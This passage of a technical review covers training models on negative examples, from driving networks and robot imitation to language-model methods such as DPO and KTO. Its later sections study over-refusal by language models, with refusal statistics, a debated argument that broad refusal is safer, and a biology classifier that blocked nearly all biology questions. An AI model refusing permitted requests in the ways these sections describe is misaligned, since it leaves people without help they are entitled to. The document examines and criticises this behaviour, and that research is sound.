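Any training on negatives can teach a network the wrong cues, but synthesis adds new ones. For example, if every dangerous scene is rendered and every ordinary one is recorded, a network can learn to brake when an image looks rendered. In ChauffeurNet's perturbed examples, the car's past path has a bend that real paths seldom have. Hiding past positions in half of the examples removes that clue from those examples, though the researchers may not have done it for that reason. They also tested the final network with stop signs and other vehicles erased from the input drawing. It responded correctly in all the scenarios, so it was reacting to those objects rather than to something that accompanied them.

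Tian and colleagues discard badly reconstructed scenes and mix the rest with real recordings. The best evidence against the objection comes from Seyam and colleagues, whose comparison scenes all came from one renderer. Recognising that renderer's output can't explain why training on targeted attacks worked so much better than training on the other scenes. The main test also used a different renderer. On a second test, which used the training renderer, DiffusionDrive collided least after training on near-collisions with the recorded path as the correct answer. After the same training, it crashed in 38.8 percent of the main tests. A close match between training and test can therefore be misleading, because in the second test the planner's choices don't move the car and the correct answer is a path that ignores the attacker.

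NegWAM's scoring task is more vulnerable to shortcuts. The good path always comes from a recording and the bad ones from the list, so a network could do well by learning to recognize paths from the list. Zhang and colleagues gave both kinds of path the same format and showed, for three scenes, that each expert path scored well only in its own scene. This rules out a score based only on the path's shape in those cases, but three scenes are very few. Scoring safe paths from the same list would be a better check. The distance penalty doesn't have this weakness because it involves no classifier.

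### Who decided what is unsafe?

In all of these methods except D-REX, the designers specified what counts as unsafe, and their choices can have odd effects. ChauffeurNet's collision loss counts pixels, each 20 centimetres wide. A pedestrian covers about six pixels and a car about 200, so the loss for driving straight through a car can be about 30 times the loss for driving through a person.

Training a network on a program's verdicts about which paths are unsafe is useful because the program uses information the car won't have. It checks each path against the recorded future positions of other road users, which a planner on the road has to predict from sensor data.

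Using the same program to label the training data and grade the result is harder to defend. Shang et al. and Zhang et al. both do this, so part of their gains may come from learning the program's particular rules. Shang et al. admit that a fixed formula can't capture every risk. In their experiments, a policy trained on the program's score alone made more progress but had a no-collision score of 95.3, compared with 97.9 when training also rewarded similarity to human drivers. The human recordings evidently contained some caution that the formula left out.

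## Training language models on good and bad behaviour together

Shang and colleagues trained their driving policy on pairs of preferred and rejected paths, a technique that came from language models. Bad examples are easy to get for language models, because the model can write as many as people or programs can mark. A language model is a policy whose state is the text so far and whose action is the next *token*, a word or part of a word. A whole response is a trajectory. The network gives every token a score, called a *logit*, and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training that makes a bad response less likely must therefore make other responses more likely, and those responses are not always good.

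### Lowering the probability of bad text

Ordinary training raises the probability of text that people wrote. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, added a term that lowers the probability of tokens marked as bad. If p(c) is the model's probability for a bad token c at some step, the *unlikelihood loss* is

−Σ ln(1 − p(c))

where the sum covers the bad tokens at that step. The loss reaches zero when p(c) does, so it has a floor. Minimising ln p(c) directly would have none, which is the same problem as maximising a KL divergence.

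The researchers wanted to reduce repetition. When a conventionally trained model always picked the likeliest next token, 44 percent of its four-word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.6 percent in human text. Penalising tokens that had already appeared lowered this to 28 percent. The researchers then had the model write continuations and penalised the phrases it repeated, which cut the figure to 5.8 percent after only 1,500 more updates. The model predicted human text almost as well as before, and crowdworkers preferred its writing to the original model's in 82 percent of comparisons.

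### Pairs of responses

A program can find repeated phrases, but it is harder to say which token makes an answer unhelpful. People find it easier to compare two whole responses. *Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains on such comparisons and, like ContraDICE, needs both good and bad examples. It starts from the aim of earning a high reward r while staying close to a reference model π₀:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β D(π ‖ π₀)

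Here x is the prompt, y the response and β the strength of the pull toward the reference. The best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β ln [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + a term that depends only on x

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, so the last term cancels. For a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, the loss is

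−ln σ( β ln [π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)] − β ln [π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x)] )

where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)). The policy serves as its own reward model, and training needs no trial and error.

### Single responses marked good or bad

A user who reports a toxic reply doesn't supply a better one to pair it with. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for single examples. Let r now be ln[π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)], and let z be an estimate of how far the policy as a whole has moved from the reference. The loss is

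λ₊ σ(β(z − r)) for a good response

λ₋ σ(β(r − z)) for a bad one

Both curves flatten at the ends, so an example has little influence once the model gives it a very high or very low r. That limits the damage from wrong labels, but the model may also ignore correct examples that are hard to learn. The weights λ₊ and λ₋ compensate for unequal numbers of good and bad examples. With ten bad examples for every good one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend weighting each good example 10 to 15 times as heavily, though they suggest giving the bad ones more influence for tasks like preventing toxicity.

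With one 7-billion-parameter model, the method outperformed DPO even when up to 90 percent of the good examples were discarded. On another dataset, keeping only one response per prompt cut the training data by 72 percent. The resulting model won 63 percent of comparisons with the dataset's own answers, against 60 percent for DPO. Each figure has a margin of error of about 4 points, so this is closer to a tie than a win, but it is still a good result with so much less data.

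Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, go further and allow training on bad examples alone. Their objective is to

maximise α E_good[ln π(y|x)] − (1 − α) E_bad[ln π(y|x)] − β D(π₀ ‖ π)

With α = 0 the good examples drop out. The divergence from the reference then has to supply everything the model should keep. Suppose a share η of the reference model's responses are bad, with distribution N. Removing them leaves (π₀ − ηN)/(1 − η), the same subtraction that SafeDICE performs on a log of runs. Copying what is left means maximising

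Σ (π₀ − ηN) ln π = −D(π₀ ‖ π) − η E_bad[ln π] + constant

and dividing by η gives the objective above with β = 1/η. In most of their experiments half of the sampled responses counted as bad, which makes β equal to 2, the value they used. On simulated control tasks, learning from bad examples alone needed a β above 1, and without the divergence term it could quickly collapse.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues also tried the objective on recordings of a robot arm stacking objects. Cloning all 140,000 episodes earned an average reward of 24. A learned value function marked each step of the first 40,000 episodes as good or bad, and cloning only the good steps earned 27. Cloning everything while pushing away from the bad steps earned 77, and adding the good steps as a third signal earned 93. They say they built the dataset to make the effect strong. They do not report a result for cloning only the good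 steps from all 140,000 episodes. That comparison would be useful, and the value function could have marked the remaining episodes too.

### Where the probability goes

The DPO loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the good and bad responses. It can fall while both responses become less likely, as long as the bad one's log-probability drops more. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this *likelihood displacement*.

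Suppose a model can answer a question with "No", "Never" or "Yes", and a training pair has "No" as the preferred answer and "Never" as the rejected one. In the model, the answers lie on a scale from disagreement to agreement, with "Never" at −3, "No" at −2 and "Yes" at +2. An answer's logit is its position times the model's internal state, plus a constant. Training raises the logit of "No" relative to that of "Never" by moving the state in the direction −2 − (−3) = +1, toward agreement. The table shows the effect with β = 0.1.

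| | Before training | State moved by 0.5 | State moved by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | 60% | 39% | 10% |
| Never (rejected) | 30% | 12% | 2% |
| Yes | 10% | 49% | 88% |
| DPO loss | 0.693 | 0.668 | 0.644 |

The measure that training uses still improves. Real training also adjusts the positions of the answers, which can counteract the effect, and real models use thousands of dimensions instead of one. But Razin and colleagues prove that the same geometry matters in real models. The preferred answer loses more probability the more its vector resembles the rejected answer's, and that probability goes to answers whose vectors point along the difference between the two.

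They confirmed this by training small models on one prompt at a time. When a 1-billion-parameter model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01 on average, and the probability of "Yes" rose sharply.

The same thing happened in safety training. Razin and colleagues had two chat models each write two responses to unsafe prompts, then used DPO to train them to prefer refusals. The share of prompts that Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused fell from 74.4 to 33.4 percent, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5 to 54.8 percent. The models became less safe even though nothing in the training discouraged over-refusal or rewarded helpfulness. In more than 70 percent of the pairs, both responses were refusals and a separate reward model had picked the better one, so making the worse refusal less likely also made the models less likely to refuse in general.

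One fix is to remove the pairs that are too similar. Razin and colleagues add up the network's internal vectors over the steps of each response, giving H₊ for the preferred response and H₋ for the rejected one, and score the pair by

H₊ · H₋ − ‖H₊‖²

Training on the 5 percent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the drop and raised the refusal rate. Adding an ordinary cloning term for the preferred response, −ln π(y₊|x), also prevented the drop but raised refusals less. The filter has to discard most of the pairs, though. Keeping 15 percent still worked, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

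This need not contradict the idea that near misses teach the most. Winston's near misses differed from an arch in the one respect that mattered, while two refusals differ only in respects that don't matter. A genuine near miss could still be risky if the network represents the two responses almost identically. Pairs of one refusal and one harmful answer tended to get low scores, so a designer could do much of the filtering by keeping only those pairs.

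Training without pairs can have the same problem. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that if the learning rate is too high, good examples lose probability along with bad ones. Abdolmaleki and colleagues' divergence term gives some protection by penalising the loss of probability from any answer the reference model gives. If "Never" is the only bad answer in the example, their ideal policy answers "No" 86 percent of the time and "Yes" 14 percent, the same six-to-one ratio as before. Their experiments don't address whether a trained network reaches this policy. Researchers are still proposing new losses, such as *SLIME* (2026), which is designed to keep likelihoods stable during preference training.

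### Agents trained on failed runs

Language models also act as agents that browse websites or operate simulated households, and their failed attempts are trajectories in the ordinary sense. *Learning From Failure* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) keeps cloning as the training method but adds a sentence to each task, which asks for a correct solution if the run succeeded and an incorrect one if it failed. When the agent is used, it always gets the request for a correct solution. Physical Intelligence later used the same idea for robots in RECAP. This approach avoids pushing any probability down, but it may provide a weaker signal. Ethayarajh and colleagues tested a similar scheme for chat responses, with a marker token in place of the sentence, and it did worse than DPO in models of 13 billion parameters or more.

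*Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) describes exploration-based trajectory optimization, a method that trains an agent on pairs of failed and expert runs. The agent first learns to imitate expert runs, then attempts the training tasks itself. When an attempt earns a lower reward than the expert's run on the same task, the researchers pair the two. They then use DPO to train the agent on these pairs of whole runs, and the improved agent can attempt the tasks again to produce new failures. The table gives average rewards out of 100 for an agent built on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

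| Training | Web shopping | Science tasks, familiar | Science tasks, new variations | Household tasks, familiar | Household tasks, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning expert runs | 63.1 | 67.4 | 53.0 | 60.0 | 67.2 |
| Cloning expert runs and the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 71.6 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Pairing failures with expert runs | 67.4 | 73.8 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 72.4 |

The middle row shows that practice alone doesn't explain the gain. The advantage of using failures was largest on new variations of the science tasks, where the agent's own successes hardly helped.

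Since 2025, much of this research has dealt with mathematical and other reasoning, where final answers are easy to check. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to copy only solutions with wrong answers. The resulting model beat the standard instruction-tuned version by 32 percent on a mathematics competition, and came within 5 to 10 percent of a model trained on correct solutions. The wrong solutions often included self-correction and changes of approach that were worth copying. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) found that training on wrong reasoning can also help with kinds of problem outside the training data.

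Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, trained models on multiple-choice questions, using wrong answers as negative examples. During one critical phase of training, each example improved accuracy much more than each example did in training on correct answers alone. Plausible wrong answers had the most influence, and training on correct answers did little to make models less likely to give them. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) therefore trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with convincing reasoning.

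### Learning only from wrong answers

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) penalised a model for wrong answers without rewarding it for correct ones. The model wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 mathematics problems, a program checked the answers, and training lowered the probability of the wrong solutions. The table shows the percentage of problems that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved in one attempt, and in at least one of 256 attempts.

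| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Raising correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Lowering wrong solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| PPO, a standard method that uses both | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, with a tenth of the weight on correct solutions | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

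Lowering the probability of wrong solutions produced nearly all of the improvement on MATH. Raising the probability of correct ones made the model concentrate on a few approaches, so it solved fewer problems when it had many attempts. The AIME results for 256 attempts are weaker evidence, since the exam has 30 problems and the gain from 46.7% to 53.3% amounts to solving two more.

The explanation is in the update rule. If the model produced a wrong token y, training changes the logits in proportion to

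−p(y)(1 − p(y)) for y, and +p(y)p(v) for any other token v

Suppose the model gives the wrong answer 6 a probability of 0.5, the correct answer 7 a probability of 0.4, and another wrong answer, 2, a probability of 0.1. One update penalising the answer 6, with a step size of 1, changes these to 0.40, 0.50 and 0.11. The correct answer gains most because the model already rated it second. The updates shrink as a wrong answer becomes rare, which also limits how far this method pushes down its probability.

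If 2 had been the second choice, it would have gained the most probability, as "Yes" did in the earlier example. The model would then have started to answer 2, and the program would have marked that wrong too. DPO on a fixed set of pairs has no such check on which responses gain probability, which probably explains much of why lowering the probability of bad responses works so well in one case and backfires in the other.

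The method depends on the model already having learned a good deal. Zhu and colleagues also trained a smaller Qwen model in a mode where it answers without reasoning at length first. Penalising wrong answers raised its MATH score to 94.0, close to the 94.5 it scored in its reasoning mode before this training. They tested only Qwen models, which are strong at mathematics. Performance declined noticeably after hundreds of updates, but giving correct solutions a tenth of the weight prevented the decline.

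### When the "failure" is the reward model's

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to recover the reward that shaped a model during training. For each prompt, they take one response from before the model was trained to avoid toxic language and one from after, and look for a reward that scores the later one higher. Their "failures" are the pairs that the extracted reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. These pairs aren't negative demonstrations in Shiarlis and colleagues' sense, because nobody has demonstrated anything badly.

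If o₊ is the later response and o₋ the earlier one, the margin is Δ = R(o₊) − R(o₋), and one version of the loss is

max(0, M − Δ)

which penalises any pair whose margin is below M. During training, the method flags pairs with small or negative margins, requires a larger margin for them, and fits a separate correction to the reward on those pairs alone. It can also flag responses that the reward misclassifies, if toxicity labels are available. A second version replaces the margin with a Bradley-Terry loss and makes it stricter for the flagged pairs.

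The extracted reward correctly classified 82 percent of 10,000 human-labeled comments, compared with 77 percent for the reward from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. Patel and colleagues then used each reward to fine-tune a small existing language model to avoid toxic text. The model's toxicity rate was about 6 percent with their reward, 9 percent with the ordinary method's reward and 4 percent with the original reward.

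Whether the method recovers the true reward is more doubtful. Patel and colleagues report that the version without toxicity labels comes closest, but in their own results it is the furthest away. Its distance from the true reward is 0.82 to 0.85, compared with 0.69 to 0.71 for ordinary methods and 0.63 to 0.67 for the version with labels. They also prove that stricter constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, but the smaller set may exclude the true one. If two responses are equally harmless, their true margin is zero, so requiring a large margin rules out the true reward.

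## Avoidance that is too broad or tied to the wrong cue

A label on a skidding run or a toxic reply marks the example as bad but doesn't identify what was wrong with it. Any feature that is common in the bad examples and rare in the good ones fits the labels equally well. A learner that picks the wrong feature may avoid harmless behaviour and may also continue the dangerous behaviour.

Suppose all ten of the delivery robot's flagged runs crossed the wet lobby at night, and ten safe runs took the corridor by day. A simple classifier gives each run the score

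a · wet + b · dark − c

where "wet" and "dark" are each 1 or 0, and a positive score means unsafe. Many values of a, b and c fit these runs. A common choice is the classifier with the widest margin, which has the smallest a² + b² that still gives every flagged run at least +1 and every safe run at most −1. The solution is a = b = c = 1, so darkness counts exactly as much as wet floor.

Now an operator drives the corridor safely at night. This run requires b − c ≤ −1, and the solution changes to a = 2, b = 0 and c = 1.

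| Run | Wet | Dark | Score before the safe night run | Score after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobby at night (flagged) | 1 | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Corridor by day (safe) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Corridor at night | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Lobby by day | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Before the extra run, the dry corridor at night and the wet lobby by day both lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe, so the robot might refuse safe night deliveries and still cross the wet floor by day. Adding one safe night run corrects both errors. Treating the wet lobby as unsafe by day is still a guess, because nobody has driven the robot there by day, and the floor may be dangerous only when operators can't see the puddles.

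One run is enough here because the classifier has to fit every run. Methods that compare frequencies, such as SafeMIL, need more runs. With the extra run, one of the eleven safe runs starts in the dark, but so do all ten flagged runs, so SafeMIL's ideal cost for leaving the loading door in the dark is still 1. The designer could fix this by comparing night runs only with other night runs.

### Wrong cues in imitation

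Learners that see only good demonstrations make the same kind of mistake. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can match the driver's braking almost perfectly by braking when the light is on, but when it drives by itself, the light never comes on, so the car doesn't brake.

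To test this, they added the expert's previous action to the learner's input in five standard control tasks and video games. In the games, it appeared as a small symbol on the screen. Policies cloned with and without the extra input both predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings almost perfectly. When the policies acted for themselves, those with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the extra input improved the predictions but made the play worse.

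They also cite an earlier driving experiment that compared two networks, identical except that one could see the car's past positions. That network predicted expert driving better, but it covered about half the distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions. It also averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4, though these counts varied too much to be strong evidence. Bansal and colleagues hid the past positions in half of ChauffeurNet's examples for a similar reason.

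Statistics on the recordings may not reveal which inputs matter. In a task where a car has to get up a hill, the irrelevant input shared 0.65 bits of information with the expert's action, while the two inputs the expert used shared 0.38 and 0.71 bits. When de Haan and colleagues took the preceding state and action into account, all three figures fell below 0.03 bits, which would suggest that none of the inputs mattered. More data of the same kind may not help either. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) notes that the confusion Tien and colleagues found in learned rewards persisted even with large numbers of comparisons.

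In adversarial imitation, the discriminator can use any difference between the learner's attempts and the expert's runs as a cue. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019), in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, trained simulated robot arms from camera images, with 100 human demonstrations per task. On a task of lifting a red cube, a strengthened version of the standard method earned a reward of about 165 out of 200. When two irrelevant blocks were also on the table, the same method earned about 30.

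The discriminator had memorised where the blocks lay in the 100 demonstrations. It could therefore recognise the learner's attempts however well the arm lifted the cube, and the reward became uninformative. The same method did much better when Żołna and colleagues started the learner's attempts from block positions copied from the demonstrations. Making the discriminator generally less sensitive to detail wouldn't solve the problem, because it has to locate the red cube. *SeMAIL* (2023) describes a similar failure with video backgrounds that differed between expert and learner. The discriminator rated the learner's behaviour as having almost no chance of being the expert's until the method separated the moving body from the background.

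On a simulated hopping robot, by contrast, de Haan and colleagues found that the previous action did not confuse adversarial imitation. The results probably differ because a learner can match the expert's previous actions by acting like the expert, but it can't control where the blocks start. The delivery robot can't control when it gets dark either, so a penalty on darkness could only teach it not to make deliveries at night.

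### Refusing harmless requests

Language models that learn to refuse harmful requests often also refuse harmless ones that resemble them, which is called *over-refusal*. *XSTest* (2023) introduced a set of safe questions that look unsafe. One version of Llama 2 refused to explain how to blow up a balloon and called the question meaningless. *XSTest* attributes such refusals to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words. *OR-Bench* (2024) also contains harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

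*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models on both benchmarks and two others, using other language models to judge the answers. The table shows some of the OR-Bench results.

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Unsafe answers to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
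| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Of the 21 models, Airavata refused harmless requests most often, yet it still answered more than a tenth of the harmful ones unsafely, as one would expect from a model that reacts to the wrong cues. Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless requests and the rate of answering harmful ones unsafely were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

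Some of the cues were the names of groups of people. Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.6 percent of the harmless prompts in a hate-speech dataset, but 16.3 percent of the harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Hateful text mentions such groups far more often than ordinary text does, so a group's name works as a cue, just as darkness does for the robot.

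These are small or older models, and the leading developers now report much lower rates. In late 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23 percent of harmless requests on sensitive topics, according to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) compares several newer models on prompts in seven languages. Anthropic tested each model without and then with the standing instructions it receives in the company's consumer product.

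| Model | Safe responses to harmful requests, alone | With instructions | Harmless requests refused, alone | With instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

The instructions made every model both safer and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Individual models can therefore face a trade-off even though the correlation across models is near zero. The trade-off was small for Fable 5.1, which gave safe responses to almost 5 percent more of the harmful requests and refused about one more harmless request in 300. Training can also improve safety and helpfulness together. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than OpenAI's earlier models and was more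 helpful with legitimate ones.

### Why excess caution is easy to miss

If researchers measure only violations, unnecessary restrictions look harmless or even like progress. A robot that never leaves the loading door, for example, would have a perfect safety record. Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to 99.78 percent of harmful requests, but it refused harmless ones more than four times as often as Sonnet 4.5, which the safety score alone would not have shown.

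Tests of usefulness on ordinary tasks can also miss avoidance that is too broad. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) tested two existing defences against attempts to trick a language model into giving harmful answers. With either defence, the model refused fewer than 1 percent of ordinary science, mathematics and coding questions. On XSTest, which checks for needless refusals, the refusal rate was 12.2 percent without a defence, and the two defences raised it by 8.3 and 16.1 percentage points.

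The test may also leave out the part of the system that refuses requests. Anthropic's figures exclude the separate classifiers that screen requests in its products. Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of harmless requests when tested without them. But *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on outside tests of the released product, cites a testing company's finding that the product refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions.

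An agent that avoids a place gathers no evidence that the place is harmless. A robot that wrongly treats a wet floor as safe will eventually skid and record the mistake, but one that wrongly treats a dark corridor as dangerous never makes the run that would correct it. Errors of caution therefore accumulate. Suppose the designer would tolerate a mishap on 10 percent of visits, but the robot permanently gives up on any place where it has had one. If the true mishap rate at a set of places is only 5 percent, the robot will give up on about half of them within 14 visits to each, because the chance of 14 visits without a mishap is 0.95¹⁴, or about 0.49.

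### Is excess caution worth its price?

The argument for broad avoidance weighs the harm an action might cause against the benefit lost by avoiding it when it is safe. If a useful action has benefit B and the possible harm is H, avoiding the action is right whenever the probability of harm is above B/H. For a parcel that arrives six steps late, this threshold may be high. If an answer with a benefit of 1 could instead contribute to a catastrophe with a harm of 10 million, the threshold is one in 10 million, and nearly every request that touches the subject exceeds it.

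Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with a classifier that redirected almost all biology questions to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that harmful and beneficial requests in biology are hard to tell apart. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. Anthropic expected many false alarms but accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months.

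One reply is that the argument only covers severe harms. It can justify blocking questions about viruses, but not refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon. It also holds only if the extra caution reduces the harm. A robot that avoids darkness makes fewer deliveries and can still skid during the day.

Refusals can also drive people to other AI models. *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to the founder of a company that routes requests between models, its users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. If those other models have weaker safeguards, some of the safety gain is lost.

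In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and reduced these switches to the weaker model by about 85 percent. Most of the earlier blocking was therefore unnecessary by Anthropic's own standard, though blocking broadly may still have been right while no better classifier existed. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and professional research that could be misused, but it gives no figure for how many it misses, so the effect on safety is unknown. Blocking broadly for a time seems defensible where the harm would be catastrophic and a weaker model can still answer, but it is much harder to defend as a permanent rule for ordinary hazards.

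### Remedies

The safe night run worked because it shared one suspect feature with the flagged runs but lacked the real cause. Suppose the flagged runs also involved a heavy parcel, went out through the side door and took place on Fridays. A single safe run with all of these features, but on a dry floor, rules them all out as the cause. This is Winston's near miss in reverse, a safe example that differs from the bad ones in only one respect. If such a run goes wrong, at least one of the shared features caused the failure.

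Żołna and colleagues used the same idea to constrain the discriminator. They took the first ten frames of each expert and learner episode, before either had begun the task, so the two groups could differ only in irrelevant ways. Whenever the discriminator distinguished these frames at least as well as chance, training adjusted it to distinguish them less well. The reward on the task with the extra blocks rose from about 30 to about 180. The constraint didn't work alone. Without random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness, the reward was only about 10.

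An advantage of this method is that the designer doesn't have to list the irrelevant features. A similar constraint could prevent the delivery robot's classifier from using the first seconds at the loading door to distinguish flagged runs from safe ones. That would remove darkness, the side door and the heavy parcel as cues, but also any real cause that was present from the start, such as a worn tyre.

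For language models, the equivalent of the safe night run is a harmless request that looks dangerous. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) generates training prompts of 18 types, including figurative language, fiction, historical discussion and jargon that sounds alarming out of context. One filter removes prompts that turn out to be harmful. Another removes prompts that the model being trained did not answer helpfully, which could discard the ones it most needs to train on. The best evidence for the approach from a deployed system is Anthropic's biology classifier. Its developers described permitted uses in detail, asked experts to review the changes and generated new training data from the revised rules.

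Asking the demonstrator can replace some of these examples. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to act with any subset of its inputs hidden, with each subset representing a different hypothesis about what the expert attends to. They then found the situations where these hypotheses led to the most different actions and asked the expert what to do there. For the delivery robot, it would be useful to ask the operator whether they would take a dry corridor in the dark.

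On two simple control tasks, the expert's answers identified the right inputs. About 20 questions were enough to do well on the hill-climbing task, while a standard method, which asks the expert about the states its own policy reaches, needed hundreds. Questions didn't help on the video games. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to playing well. Running the candidate policies and comparing their total rewards worked better, and took only tens of attempts on the simple tasks. But learning a safety rule this way could mean skidding to find out what causes skids.

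*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) uses neither questions nor rewards. It varies the state in which a run starts, then hides the inputs that appear to cause confusion. The method can hide too many inputs, but varying the starting state provably reduces this problem. On a pole-balancing task, it performed nearly as well as a policy whose misleading inputs had been removed by hand. Operators can make this kind of change by starting some of the robot's safe runs at night, which does not require crossing the lobby.

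Testing on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones is the most direct way to find overbroad avoidance, whatever the training method. The test needs to cover the complete system, including any classifier outside the model, and it needs to stay difficult. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests when tested on its own, so that test can no longer show whether the next model is any better. A matched set of harmful requests is just as necessary, because a model that answers everything would also score perfectly on the harmless ones.

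## How much negative demonstrations add in experiments

Negative demonstrations can make a learner too cautious, so they have to improve its performance enough to justify that risk. Most comparisons between methods can't isolate this improvement, because the methods differ in more than their data. The best evidence comes from experiments that keep the method fixed and add or remove negative demonstrations.

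### Adding labels to the same recordings

The ContraDICE experiments provide the cleanest test. Hoang and colleagues trained the method on one expert run and a large unlabeled set, then trained it again with some low-quality runs labeled as bad. They used 10 bad runs for each of the eight walking and running datasets and 25 for each of the other ten. The bad runs were already in the unlabeled set, so the second training added only the labels.

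The average score rose from 78.8 to 94.1, where 100 is a reference expert's score, and results improved on every dataset. The table shows some of the results, with the standard deviation across evaluations of five training runs.

| Task and source of the bad runs | Without bad runs | With bad runs |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a ball by hand, cloned data | 34.5 ± 13.9 | 92.1 ± 11.1 |
| Hopping, medium data | 70.6 ± 17.9 | 103.7 ± 16.3 |
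| Hopping, random data | 79.4 ± 33.1 | 93.6 ± 20.5 |
| Hammering, cloned data | 66.5 ± 26.3 | 74.3 ± 17.8 |
| Cheetah running, random data | 84.4 ± 5.3 | 86.7 ± 5.0 |
| Opening a door, human data | 104.7 ± 1.5 | 105.0 ± 1.2 |

The median gain was 9 points, and five datasets accounted for two thirds of the total gain. The bad runs added an average of 6.5 points on the eight datasets where the method already scored above 95, and 22 points on the other ten, where there was more room to improve.

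If the deviations came entirely from differences between the five training runs, only the five largest gains would be more than twice their standard error. The 14-point gain for hopping with random data would be less than one standard error.

The improvement on all 18 datasets is less striking because the comparison slightly favours the bad runs. The version without them is the same method with α, the weight on avoidance, set to zero. In the full version α varies from 0.2 to 0.8 between datasets, and trying several weights and keeping the best will seldom give a worse score than setting α to zero. Suppose the bad runs were useless and the average score at each weight had a standard error of 9 points. If the same training runs were used to choose the weight and report the score, the best of nine weights would look about 13 points better than it really was. This kind of selection can't explain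 a gain of 58 points, but it could explain many of the smaller gains.

It also isn't clear how much the labels improved the score. Hoang and colleagues added 30 expert runs to the cheetah's random dataset, which has about a thousand. Somebody who picked ten runs from the combined set without watching them and labelled them all bad would have roughly a three in four chance of being right about all ten. If labels chosen this way raised the score as much as real ones, the improvement would come from the extra term in the objective, and nobody would need to watch the runs to label them.

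Because the bad runs were low-reward rather than unsafe, the gain says little about avoiding harm.

### The same bad runs in other methods

SafeDICE and the adapted discriminator-weighted cloning also received the bad runs, but they averaged 19.5 and 9.2, below the 26.4 from simply cloning the unlabeled data. The comparison puts SafeDICE at a disadvantage because it doesn't use expert runs and wasn't given one.

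Two kitchen datasets account for about two thirds of SafeDICE's shortfall. Cloning scored 45.5 and 42.1 on them, while SafeDICE scored 2.8 and 1.5. All the unlabeled kitchen data except one complete run comes from the same source as the bad runs, and much of it is evidently useful. Subtracting the bad behaviour therefore left SafeDICE with almost nothing to imitate. On the hopping task with random data, where the bad runs contained little worth imitating, SafeDICE scored 41.1 and cloning scored 4.9.

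### How many unsafe runs does a learner need?

The SafeDICE experiments use unsafe demonstrations, which are closer to the delivery robot's problem. The table uses results from Jang and colleagues to compare SafeDICE with cloning the unlabeled runs.

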